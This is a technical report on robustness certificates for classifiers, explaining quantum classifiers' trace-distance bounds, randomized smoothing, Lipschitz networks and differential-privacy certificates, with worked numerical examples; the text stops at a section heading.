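# Robustness certificates that do not depend on the model, and bounds that use only the number of classes

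## Classifiers, adversarial examples and certificates

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog". Modern classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and many of them can be made to switch their answer by a change to the input too small for a person to notice. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated distance of a particular input will switch the answer. Most certificates depend on facts about the particular model, such as its weights. A few need hardly any, and one of these, for classifiers on noisy quantum computers, uses only the number of classes and the scores the classifier gives them for that input.

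A classifier with K classes computes K scores for each input x, y_1(x) to y_K(x), which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The score y_k(x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to class k, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The margin is the top score minus the runner-up score. The running example has two classes, A and B, with scores 0.9 and 0.1 at some input, so the prediction is A and the margin is 0.8. The top score determines the margin when there are two classes, but not when there are more. For example, a top score of 0.4 gives a margin of 0.35 if the runner-up score is 0.05, but only 0.01 if the runner-up score is 0.39.

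### Adversarial examples

A score of 0.9 applies only to one input, not to the inputs near it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of nearby inputs to two groups. Biggio and colleagues treated evading a trained classifier as a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in image classifiers and called the altered inputs adversarial examples. Such inputs take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. The search for them is still called an "attack", although the mathematics does not require an attacker.

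*Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries* (Du, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) formally defines an adversarial example. Given an input σ that the classifier correctly places in class C, a second input ρ is an adversarial example if the classifier places it in another class and the distance between σ and ρ is at most a small threshold L. The definition requires a choice of distance. For images, a common choice is the ℓ₂ distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. Changing one pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ₂ distance of 0.1, and so does changing a hundred pixels by 0.01 each.

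### Attacks and certificates

Every input has a true robust radius, the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. This radius is usually infeasible to compute exactly for large neural networks. Brau and colleagues note that deciding exactly whether a common kind of network is robust at a given distance is NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known method grows explosively in the worst case. In practice, people compute upper and lower bounds on the radius instead.

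A successful attack gives an upper bound on the true radius. If it finds an adversarial example at distance 0.7, the true radius is at most 0.7. A certificate gives a lower bound, so a certified radius of 0.4 means that the true radius is at least 0.4. A failed attack does not establish a lower bound, because a better attack may succeed. Brau and colleagues describe many defences that withstood the attacks of their day but later failed against better-tuned ones. An estimate of the radius is not a certificate either. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives the example of the CLEVER score, which is quick to compute and useful for comparing models but is not guaranteed to lie below the true radius.

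In the running example, suppose that neither score can change by more than d when the input moves a distance d. Then at distance d the score of A is at least 0.9 − d and the score of B is at most 0.1 + d, so a certificate can guarantee that A stays ahead at every distance below 0.4, half the margin. Without the assumed limit on how fast the scores change, a classifier with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 could change its answer at distance 0.001. Most certificates have to derive a limit of this kind from the model.

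A certificate is sound if its radius never exceeds the true radius. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) calls a sound certificate complete if its radius also equals the true one. For a two-class linear classifier, which predicts by the sign of w·x + b, the radius |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ is both sound and complete because it is exactly the distance to the boundary. Other methods are sound only with a probability chosen in advance, such as 99.9%. The same paper warns that rounding errors can make a computed radius unsound even when its formula is sound.

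Tightness is a different property from completeness. A certificate is tight if it cannot be enlarged without further information, because some classifier consistent with the information it uses fails just beyond the certified radius. In the example, 0.4 is tight because a classifier whose two scores change at the maximum permitted rate in opposite directions reaches a tie at exactly that distance. The actual classifier's scores may change more slowly, giving it a true radius of 0.6. The certificate is then still sound and tight, but it is 0.2 below the true radius, and only more information about that classifier could raise it to 0.6.

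Such gaps are hard to measure in practice because the true radius is usually unknown. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which deals with models that output a number instead of a class, compared certified radii with radii found by attack on 100 samples from a task with rotated handwritten digits. In 18 cases the attack reached its search limit of 5 pixels. In the other 82, the attack radius was on average 3.4 times the certified one. This factor reflects both how conservative the certificate is and how weak the attack is, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The paper reports 98% soundness because in two cases the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, which a sound certificate does not allow.

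A certificate does not show that a prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong at an input, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Being robust is also different from being certifiable. A model may resist every attack even though there is no way to prove its robustness, while a linear classifier with small margins can be proved robust, but only within tiny radii.

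### Quantum states and measurements

This report covers quantum classifiers because Du and colleagues proved the class-count bound for them. The survey *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) also describes the guarantee as depending only on the number of output classes. Readers need some matrix algebra to follow the argument, but no physics.

The smallest quantum system is the qubit, the quantum version of a bit. A density matrix describes its state. This is a 2 × 2 matrix with no negative eigenvalues and a trace (the sum of the diagonal entries, written Tr) of 1. With semicolons separating the rows, the state "zero" is (1, 0; 0, 0) and the state "one" is (0, 0; 0, 1). The textbook *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) explains that the diagonal entries are the probabilities of reading 0 or 1 in the standard measurement, and the off-diagonal entries express how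 far the two possibilities are in superposition. A system of n qubits needs a matrix with 2ⁿ rows, which is over a million for 20 qubits. The input to a quantum classifier can be a state from a physical experiment or ordinary data encoded as a state.

A state is either pure or mixed. With a pure state, there is no uncertainty about which state the system is in. "Zero" is pure, and so is "plus", (½, ½; ½, ½). A mixed state is a weighted average of pure states. For example, preparing "zero" or "one" according to a coin toss gives the completely mixed state, (½, 0; 0, ½). The standard measurement gives 0 half the time for both "plus" and the completely mixed state. A measurement designed to recognise "plus" distinguishes them, because "plus" passes it every time and the completely mixed state passes half the time.

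A measurement assigns each class k a matrix Π_k, called an operator. The operators have no negative eigenvalues and add up to the identity matrix. The score of class k at the state ρ is

y_k(ρ) = Tr(Π_k ρ).

The formula also covers a trained quantum classifier that first runs the state through a circuit, because the circuit can be absorbed into the operators. Weber, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing*, work through a one-qubit classifier that gives the running example's scores. If one angle is changed to keep every entry real, Π_A is (0.9, 0.3; 0.3, 0.1) and Π_B is (0.1, −0.3; −0.3, 0.9). For real symmetric matrices like these, Tr(Π_k ρ) is found by multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding the results. At "zero" that gives 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

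The score is linear in the state, so the score of a mixture of states is the same mixture of their scores. For example, class A scores 0.9 at "zero" and 0.1 at "one", so it scores 0.5 at the completely mixed state, which is an equal mixture of the two. Neural networks do not have this property. *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (Guan and Ying, 2026) shows that linearity turns the search for the true robust radius into a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods can solve exactly if the whole classifier is available for inspection. The number of steps grows as K·N^6.5, where K is the number of classes and N is the number of rows of the density matrix. This is polynomial in N, but N doubles with every qubit, and at 20 qubits the formula gives about 10³⁹ steps per class.

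### Distances between states

The trace distance τ(ρ, σ) is half the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of ρ − σ. It runs from 0 for identical states to 1 for states that a single measurement can always tell apart. For two one-qubit states whose density matrices have real entries, the difference has the form (a, b; b, −a), and the trace distance is √(a² + b²). The trace distance between "zero" and "plus" is √(¼ + ¼), about 0.71.

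The trace distance between two quantum states is the most that the probability of any measurement outcome can differ between them. A quantum classifier is a measurement, so moving the state by a trace distance of τ changes each of its scores by at most τ. The assumption that gave a radius of 0.4 earlier therefore holds for every quantum classifier. Weber and colleagues prove the general result that the prediction cannot change as long as the trace distance stays below half the margin.

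An attacker trying to change the one-qubit classifier's prediction for "zero" fails with the state "plus", because A still scores 0.8 there. The state "minus", (½, −½; −½, ½), is equally far from "zero" but lowers A's score to 0.2, so the attack succeeds and the true radius is at most 0.71. A better attack uses the mixed state (0.68, −0.24; −0.24, 0.32), where the two classes tie at 0.5. Its trace distance from "zero" is √(0.32² + 0.24²) = 0.4, which equals the certified radius, so the certificate is exact for this classifier.

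Fidelity measures how similar two states are. It is 1 for identical states and 0 for perfectly distinguishable ones, the reverse of the trace distance τ. When one of the states is pure, the fidelity F is the probability that the other state passes a test for being the pure one. If the pure state is "zero", F is the top-left entry of the other state's matrix. The general formula is F(ρ, σ) = (Tr √(√ρ σ √ρ))². *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* and some other sources leave out the final square, so fidelities from different sources may not be directly comparable. With the square, the two measures satisfy 1 − √F ≤ τ ≤ √(1 − F).

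| State | Density matrix | Trace distance from "zero" | Fidelity with "zero" | Score of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | (1, 0; 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| plus | (½, ½; ½, ½) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| minus | (½, −½; −½, ½) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| completely mixed | (½, 0; 0, ½) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| one | (0, 0; 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Three of these states have the same fidelity with "zero" but are not all at the same trace distance from it, so a radius in one measure does not convert exactly into a radius in the other.

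For two classes with scores 0.9 and 0.1, Weber and colleagues certify every state whose fidelity F with the original exceeds 0.8, and they prove that this bound is tight. They illustrate it with a pure state at fidelity 0.75, where some classifier that gives the top class 0.9 at the original state gives it only about 0.44. If both the original state and the attacker's are pure, the same result allows a trace distance of up to √0.2, about 0.45, compared with 0.4 when mixed states are included. A formula from Guan and Ying gives the same limit on 1 − F, ½(√0.9 − √0.1)² = 0.2.

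Guan and Ying also describe a test of their formula on a 20-qubit superconducting processor, where the task was to tell handwritten Qs from Ts. Over ten inputs, the distance an attack needed, measured as 1 − F, exceeded the certified distance by 0.00296 on average, which they take as evidence that the formula is tight. How much this gap matters depends on the scores. It is negligible next to a certified distance of 0.2, but at scores of 0.55 and 0.45 the formula certifies only 0.0025, and the same gap would exceed the certified distance.

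### Noise and repeated runs

With probability p, depolarising noise replaces a state with the completely mixed state. For a density matrix ρ with D rows, Du and colleagues write the result as p·I/D + (1 − p)ρ, where I is the identity matrix. With p = 0.5, "zero" becomes (0.75, 0; 0, 0.25). By linearity, the score of A falls from 0.9 to 0.7, halfway between 0.9 and 0.5, and the score of B rises to 0.3. The classifier still predicts A, but the margin drops from 0.8 to 0.4. Trace distances between inputs are also multiplied by 1 − p, so the distance between "zero" and "plus" falls from 0.71 to 0.35.

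A quantum classifier's scores have to be estimated from repeated runs. Each run ends in a measurement that returns one label at random, with probabilities equal to the scores, such as 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. To estimate the scores, one prepares the input again for each run and counts how often each label appears. In a simulation by Du and colleagues of a noisy classifier for iris flowers, the exact score of the predicted class was 54.46%, and the estimates from 50, 500 and 5,000 runs were 51.5%, 52.9% and 55.2%.

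A certificate has to allow for this error. Weber and colleagues take the observed share of the most frequent label and subtract √(ln(1/α) / 2N), where N is now the number of runs and α the accepted risk that the true score lies lower still. If what remains is one half or less, the procedure issues no certificate. Suppose label A turns up in exactly 90% of the runs and α is 0.001:

| Runs | Guaranteed score of A | Certified trace distance (half the margin) |
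|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | none |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| no limit | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Halving the sampling error takes four times as many runs. Depolarising noise with p = 0.5 halves the margin, so estimating the margin to the same relative precision also takes four times as many runs as it would without noise.

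## What it means for a certificate not to depend on the model

The half-margin rule certifies a trace distance of 0.4 for every quantum classifier with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, whatever circuit produces them. Researchers call such certificates "black-box", "model-agnostic" or "independent of the model". These words can stand for three different claims:

- Queries are enough: anyone who can submit inputs and read the answers can compute the certificate without seeing the weights.
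- The formula contains no constant of the model: it may use the scores at the input, but no weight, architecture or sensitivity limit.
- The statement holds for every possible classifier.

A certificate can satisfy one of these without the others. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies an inspector who can only ask a classifier for labels. In its simplest case, the classifier divides the plane into two classes with a straight line. If an attacker may move a point by a total of at most 1 along the two axes, the reachable points form a diamond. The inspector can determine whether the label can change by querying the centre and the four corners, because if all the corners share the centre's label, so does every point in the diamond.

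The inspector does not need the weights here, but does need to know that the boundary is straight, because a curved one could enter the diamond between the corners. If the reachable points form a disc, knowing that the boundary is straight is not enough. However many points the inspector queries, the boundary can cut off a sliver of the disc that contains none of them. The inspector can still solve the problem if either answer is acceptable when the nearest change of label lies between distance 1 and 1 + γ, and the number of queries per input then grows as 1/√γ.

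A formula without model constants can also require full access to the model. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) applied a general formula to decision trees, but calculated the scores from each tree's structure instead of estimating them from queries.

The claim about every classifier is the easiest to misread. "Every classifier with these scores at x keeps its label up to radius R" is conditional on the scores, and the half-margin rule is a true statement of this kind for quantum classifiers. Without that condition, the claim becomes "Every classifier keeps its label up to radius R", which cannot be true for any positive radius. Du and colleagues write that their bound is "dependent only on the number of possible class categories", which sounds like the unconditional claim. The number of classes does imply some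 limits on how robust classifiers can be.

### The class count alone certifies nothing

When the number of classes K is at least 2, the only radius that K alone can justify for every classifier with K classes is zero. If a rule gave a positive radius around an input x, another input z would lie inside it. A classifier could give label 2 to z and label 1 to every other input, so its label would change inside the radius and the rule would be wrong. If K is more than 2 and every label has to occur, the remaining labels can go to inputs far from x.

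Digital images are a trivial exception. Two different images differ by at least one brightness step in at least one pixel, so a radius smaller than one step is always safe, but only because no image other than x lies within it.

Ashtiani and colleagues use the same single-point classifiers to show that queries can fail completely. Whatever points the inspector queries, the exception can be at another point. The scores at x do not help either without a limit on how fast they can change.

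Excluding strange classifiers would not make the rule valid, because a classifier with a straight boundary at half the proposed radius from x is also a counterexample.

Knowing the noise level σ as well as the number of classes K is still not enough to determine a certified radius. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most frequent label, removes single-point exceptions because almost no noisy copy lands on them, but it does not move straight boundaries. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves that smoothing a two-class linear classifier with Gaussian noise leaves it unchanged, and that the paper's certified radius then equals the true distance to the boundary. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5 and an input x is 0.001 from the boundary. About 50.08% of the noisy copies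 then fall on the same side as x, and the certified radius is 0.001. Another input to the same classifier, with the same K and σ, may be at distance 1 and so have a certified radius of 1.

Quantum classifiers also cannot have single-point exceptions, since no score can change by more than the trace distance. Their margins can still be arbitrarily small. Let Π_A be (0.505, −0.4; −0.4, 0.495) and let Π_B be the identity minus Π_A. At the state "zero" the scores are 0.505 for A and 0.495 for B, so the prediction is A. At "plus", the score for A is 0.1. Suppose an attacker replaces "zero" with "plus" 2% of the time. By linearity, the score for A falls to 0.98 × 0.505 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.497, and the prediction becomes B. The attacker has moved the state by a trace distance of only 0.02 × 0.71, or about 0.014. If the score for A at "zero" is closer to one half, an even smaller move is enough.

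Depolarising noise with p = 0.5 moves both of A's scores halfway to 0.5, to 0.5025 and about 0.498. The prediction still changes at the same state, and the same holds for every p below 1. At p = 1 all inputs have the same scores, so the classifier is useless. Similar measurements exist for every other input state, and any additional classes can have operators equal to zero, so K and p alone are not enough to certify any robustness.

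In the certificate of Du and colleagues, the rule that turns scores into a radius depends on the number of classes, but the scores themselves have to be measured at each input. In their iris example, with two classes and p = 0.5, the rule certifies a trace distance of 0.02 if the top noisy score is more than 1.08 times the other, and a distance of 0.2 if it is more than 1.96 times the other. These thresholds are the same for every two-class classifier of this type. The flower in the example had a ratio of 1.20, which is enough for 0.02 but not for 0.2, and a flower with a ratio of 1.05 would get neither.

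Du and colleagues use this condition to reconcile their bound for two classes with an earlier result by Liu and Wittek. The earlier result implies that quantum classifiers become less robust as the dimension of the state grows, but the two-class bound does not contain the dimension. Du and colleagues explain that the two are compatible because the earlier result allows all input states, while their bound covers only those that satisfy the condition on the scores.

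Even the rule can depend on the model's design, because it contains the dimension of the final measurement. This dimension is 2 for the two-class quantum neural network in the iris example, but for a quantum kernel classifier it is the full dimension of the state, which doubles with each added qubit.

### Testing the distinction on three cases

A classifier that labels every input A has an infinite true radius. Anyone who can read its code can see this, but label queries alone cannot establish it, because the next input could be an exception. Randomized smoothing can certify a finite radius from queries. If every noisy copy is labeled A, the formula of Cohen and colleagues certifies, with 99.9% confidence, a radius of about 1.5σ after 100 copies, 3.2σ after 10,000 and 3.8σ after 100,000.

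In that example, only sampling error keeps the radius finite, because with Gaussian noise an exact score of 1 would certify an infinite radius. For quantum classifiers, the certified radius is limited even when the scores are exact. The constant classifier has scores of 1 and 0 at "zero", so the half-margin rule certifies a radius of 0.5. The standard measurement has the same scores at "zero", but its scores tie at the completely mixed state, which is 0.5 away. A rule that uses only the scores therefore cannot certify a larger radius for the constant classifier without also certifying it for the standard measurement, where it would be wrong.

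Two networks can compute the same function with different weights. For example, suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units, where each unit passes on its own input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, and the network adds the results. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But some certificates need the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. A simple upper bound on this constant is the product of the layers' largest stretch factors. The rescaling raises this product from 1 × √2, about 1.41, to 10 × √1.01, about 10.05, so a certified radius computed from this bound shrinks to about a seventh of its original size.

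A certificate based on queries or scores gives both networks the same radius, because all their answers agree. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, similarly define a black-box certificate as one whose guarantee holds for all models with the same prediction probabilities under random inputs. An exact method that reads the weights would also give both networks the same radius, because their true radius is the same. So a method can use the weights without its result depending on which of the two networks it is given.

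In the last case, the classifiers have equal scores at the input but different boundaries near it. All three classifiers below have scores of 0.9 and 0.1 at "zero".

| Operator for class A | Trace distance to the nearest tie | Certified by the half-margin rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3; 0.3, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0; 0, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0; 0, 0.9) | none | 0.4 |

Any rule that uses only these scores must return the same radius for all three, so it can return at most 0.4. Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for Gaussian smoothing. For every input change longer than the certified radius, there is a classifier with the same score bounds whose smoothed label changes. The worst such classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the input change.

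### Generality against tightness

When a certificate does not depend on the model, the same rule works for any model, including secret and very large ones. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) note in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that methods which analyse a network directly need its architecture and parameters, and that people often have to adapt these methods for new types of layer. A user can apply smoothing to any classifier, even one available only through a company's interface. If the company retrains the model, the user has to estimate the scores again but does not need a new proof. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, though, and the original model may still be fragile when used without the noise.

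The drawback is that the guarantee must hold even for the worst classifier with the same scores. Lee and colleagues write this as a minimisation, where the bound at a nearby input is the lowest score that any classifier with the same score at x could have there. Using a fact about the model removes some classifiers from the minimisation, which can raise the bound but never lower it.

They measured how much certified accuracy is lost by ignoring the model, using images of handwritten digits with only black and white pixels, where they could try every way of changing one or two pixels. For one changed pixel, the general certificate gave a certified accuracy of 92.1%, while the exact value from exhaustive search was 95.4%. For two pixels, the figures were 77.4% and 92.6%. The general certificate therefore underestimated the exact value by about 3 percentage points for one pixel and 15 for two.

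In a second experiment, they classified molecules by 1,024 yes-or-no features with smoothed decision trees. They used the tree's structure to calculate the lowest score an attacker could cause. The general bound was lower by 0.36 on average for one changed feature and by 0.40 for two. A two-class prediction changes when the score crosses one half, so gaps of this size can easily determine whether an input gets a certificate.

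The shortfall can be much worse in high dimensions. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) considers noise drawn uniformly from a ball around the input, and a classifier that answers A everywhere except in a needle-thin region. The noisy score of A stays practically 1 wherever the input moves. But a certificate based only on A's score at the original input must allow for everything outside the ball belonging to B. If the input moves by half the ball's radius in 100 dimensions, the old and new balls share only about 1% of their volume, so the certificate guarantees a score of about 0.01.

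Real classifiers show a milder form of this extreme case. In tests on small colour photographs, Ettedgui and colleagues found that the score rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images when they enlarged the ball of noise. They prove that the certificate from a single noise distribution cannot be the best possible at such points.

More queries can narrow the gap without access to the weights. Ettedgui and colleagues show that scores under enough different noise distributions bring the certificate as close as desired to the best one for the particular smoothed classifier. The looseness therefore comes from using only one set of scores, and going beyond query access is just one way to reduce it. However, their proof generally needs a number of distributions that grows exponentially with the dimension.

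Knowing one fact about a model's design can also strengthen a certificate a great deal. Schuchardt and Günnemann study classifiers of point clouds, such as the output of a laser scanner, whose answers do not change when the whole cloud shifts. Moving each of 1,000 points by 0.1 in the same direction changes the input by 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2, in ℓ₂ distance, so an ordinary smoothing certificate with a radius of 1 does not cover it. A certificate that uses the invariance subtracts the common shift before measuring the distance, which is then zero. They call this a "gray-box" certificate because it needs one fact about the model and otherwise only scores.

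These comparisons are with the best certificate that a particular classifier could have, but certificates that use the weights are also loose for large networks. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Zargarbashi and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 56.1% for smoothing at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.14, using 2,000 runs of the network per image. The method they list that analyses the network directly reaches 35.0% with one run. The two results come from different networks, so the difference does not measure the certificates alone, but it shows that a general certificate can be competitive with a specific one even though it must cover the worst case.

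## Why most classical certificates depend on the model

A quantum classifier's scores for two inputs cannot differ by more than the trace distance between those inputs, so the margin alone gives a certified radius. Classical neural networks have no such built-in limit, so people usually compute one from the network's weights.

### The Lipschitz certificate

A classifier network usually ends with a step that turns K unrestricted numbers, the logits, into scores that add up to 1. This step preserves their order, so the class with the largest logit is the prediction. Suppose the map from inputs to logits has Lipschitz constant L, with ℓ₂ distance on both sides. When the input moves by d, the list of logits moves by at most Ld. If the top logit falls by a and a rival logit rises by b, then a² + b² ≤ (Ld)², and the gap between them closes by a + b. That sum is largest when a and b are equal, which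 gives √2·Ld. The prediction therefore cannot change at any distance below

R = (top logit − runner-up logit) / (√2·L).

Brau and colleagues give the general version of this formula. If distance means the largest change in any coordinate, both logits can move by the full Ld, so the factor is 2 instead of √2. If distance means the sum of the absolute changes, the factor is 1.

A single run of the network gives the numerator, the gap between logits. The denominator is a property of the whole network, and without it even a large gap does not certify robustness. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with a small photograph and two networks. The first, an ordinary network with 56 layers, had a gap of 10.2 at the photograph, but the gap fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance. The second network had a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design, and its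 certified radius for the same photograph was about 0.24.

Even when L is exact, the formula can understate the true radius, because the logits may change more slowly around a particular input.

### Why multiplying the layers overstates the constant

Multiplying the constants of a network's layers always gives an upper bound on L, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1.

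The product can be far too large, because two layers may do their stretching in different directions. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two logits:

- The first layer multiplies x₁ by 4 and x₂ by ½, then applies ReLU.
- The second layer multiplies the first hidden unit by ½ and the second by 4.

Each layer has Lipschitz constant 4, so the product is 16. But the first logit is 2·max(0, x₁) and the second is 2·max(0, x₂), so the network's actual constant is 2. At the input (1, 0.2) the logits are 2 and 0.4, a gap of 1.6. The actual constant gives a certified radius of 1.6/(2√2), or about 0.57, which is also the true radius, since the nearest tie is at (0.6, 0.6). The product gives a certified radius of 1.6/(16√2), or about 0.07.

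The overstatement compounds with depth. A chain of ten copies of this network has an actual constant of 2¹⁰ and a product of 16¹⁰, which is about a billion times larger.

Underestimating the constant is worse than overestimating it, because it makes the certificate unsound. Brau and colleagues point out that a popular method for finding the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and too large a radius. They also describe how Tobler and colleagues audited the published code for one certified defence. Tobler and colleagues produced a model that the code certified at a distance of 1.58 on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, but attacks within that distance succeeded on more of the digits than should have been possible if the certificates were correct.

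### Networks built to have a known constant

Researchers can avoid the estimate by building the network from layers whose constant is exactly 1. These layers mainly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. A chain of orthogonal matrices also has a constant of 1, so the product rule gives the exact value. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training is difficult because an ordinary training step does not preserve orthogonality. One approach adds a penalty that pulls the matrices back towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. Another computes an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters, and a third makes each training step a small rotation.

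Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, took the third approach and trained networks with up to two billion parameters, where most earlier ones had at most 32 million. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, their network shifts some of the features by one position, which also preserves length. Their best results on four sets of photographs were:

| Photographs | Parameters | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
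|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported | not reported |

The CIFAR networks also trained on artificially generated images. For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for a radius of 1. It reached a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the earlier network in their comparison. Its accuracy without attack was 41.0%. The 41.2% at radius 0.14 lies between the 35.0% that Zargarbashi and colleagues report for a direct method and the 56.1% they report for smoothing. Unlike smoothing, the Lipschitz certificate needs only one run per image and holds with certainty.

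This method cannot certify an existing ordinary network, because the constraint has to be in place during training. It also excludes standard transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Their attention layers multiply one function of the input by another, so the rate of change has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older type common in image recognition.

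Exact verification depends on the model more than any other method. A complete verifier translates every weight and unit into a system of constraints, then either proves that no input within a given distance changes the label or finds one that does. Repeating this at different distances narrows down the true radius to any desired precision. Any change to the weights requires a new verification, which in the worst case takes too much computation for large networks.

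### A lemma from differential privacy

A different approach adds noise to limit how fast the scores can change. It borrows from differential privacy, a theory about publishing statistics from a database without revealing anyone's record. Differential privacy adds enough randomness that changing one record barely changes the probability of any published result. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treat an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their defence, PixelDP, was the first they knew of to certify a network as large as Google's Inception on ImageNet.

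The certificate rests on a short lemma. Suppose that for two inputs x and x′, every class's score at one input is at most e^ε times its score at the other. Suppose also that the score of A at x is more than e^(2ε) times the score of every other class k. Then A is also the prediction at x′. The proof is one line:

y_A(x′) ≥ e^(−ε)·y_A(x) > e^ε·y_k(x) ≥ y_k(x′).

The first step uses the limit on how far A's score can fall, the second uses the assumed lead at x, and the last uses the limit on how far a rival's score can rise. The lead has to be e^(2ε) rather than e^ε because A's score can fall and a rival's score can rise at the same time.

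Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a ratio of 9, so the lemma allows any ε below ½·ln 9, or about 1.10. At that limit, e^ε is 3 and both bounds equal 0.3.

With only two classes, the scores cannot both reach these bounds, because 0.3 and 0.3 do not add up to 1. If B's score is at most 0.3, A's is at least 0.7. The label is safe until B's score can reach one half, which takes a factor of 5. With more classes, the lemma can be exact. Suppose A scores 0.4 and six other classes score 0.1 each, a ratio of 4. If every score can change by a factor of 2, A can fall to 0.2 while one rival rises to 0.2 and the other five rise to 0.12. These scores add up to 1, and A is tied with the first rival.

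Differential privacy bounds the probabilities of random outputs, but the lemma requires a bound on scores. Lecuyer and colleagues connect the two by averaging the scores over the noise. The average of a number between 0 and 1 is the integral, over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the number exceeds t. Each of these probabilities changes by at most a factor e^ε, so the average does too. Some noise, including Gaussian noise, satisfies only the weaker form of privacy with an added δ. The top score must then exceed e^(2ε) times the runner-up score by more than (1 + e^ε)δ.

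The lemma itself contains no fact about the model. The model comes in when somebody has to establish the value of ε.

### Laplace noise and the sensitivity of the layers before it

PixelDP adds random noise to the numbers at one point in the network. With Laplace noise of scale b, the probability density of a noise value z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b). If the number underneath the noise shifts by s, the density of any result changes by a factor of at most e^(|s|/b). How far the number can shift depends on the layers before the noise. Their sensitivity Δf is the largest factor by which they can stretch a change of input, in other words their Lipschitz constant. An attack of size R shifts the number by at most Δf·R, so ε = Δf·R/b. Putting this into the lemma gives the certificate

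R < (b / 2Δf) · ln(y_A / y_B).

*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) solves the same relation for the noise scale, which must be Δf/ε to obtain a chosen ε against attacks of size 1.

With b = 1 and noisy scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is 1.10 if Δf is 1 and 0.11 if Δf is 10. The scores and the noise are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from them which radius applies.

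When noise is added to several numbers, their density ratios multiply, so the bound on the combined ratio depends on the sum of the absolute shifts. Du and colleagues instead define Δf with ℓ₂ distance, which makes the bound too small in this case. If 100 numbers each shift by 0.1, the ℓ₂ distance is 1 but the sum is 10, so the densities can differ by a factor of e^(10/b), but the ℓ₂ bound is only e^(1/b).

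The layers after the noise do not affect the certificate, because any computation on a differentially private result is just as private, provided that no connection carries the original input around the noise. The designer can therefore choose how much of the model the certificate depends on by choosing where to add the noise. Noise deep inside the network makes Δf depend on all the layers before it, and Du and colleagues note that computing it is often intractable. PixelDP avoids the computation by altering those layers during training so that their sensitivity has a fixed value. It can also leave the classifier unchanged and put the noise in an autoencoder, a separate network in front of it that learns to reproduce its input. When the noise is added to the input itself, as in Gaussian smoothing, no layers come before it, so Δf depends only on the choice of distance and the number of input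 coordinates, and the formula contains no constant of the model.

In practice the averages have to be estimated from repeated runs, so the certificate uses a lower limit for the top score and an upper limit for the runner-up. Suppose A comes up 900 times in 1,000 runs and B 100 times. At 99.9% confidence the sampling error is at most 0.062, so the guaranteed ratio is 0.838/0.162, or about 5.2. With b and Δf both 1, the certified radius falls from 1.10 to 0.82.

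### A classifier whose sensitivity can be worked out

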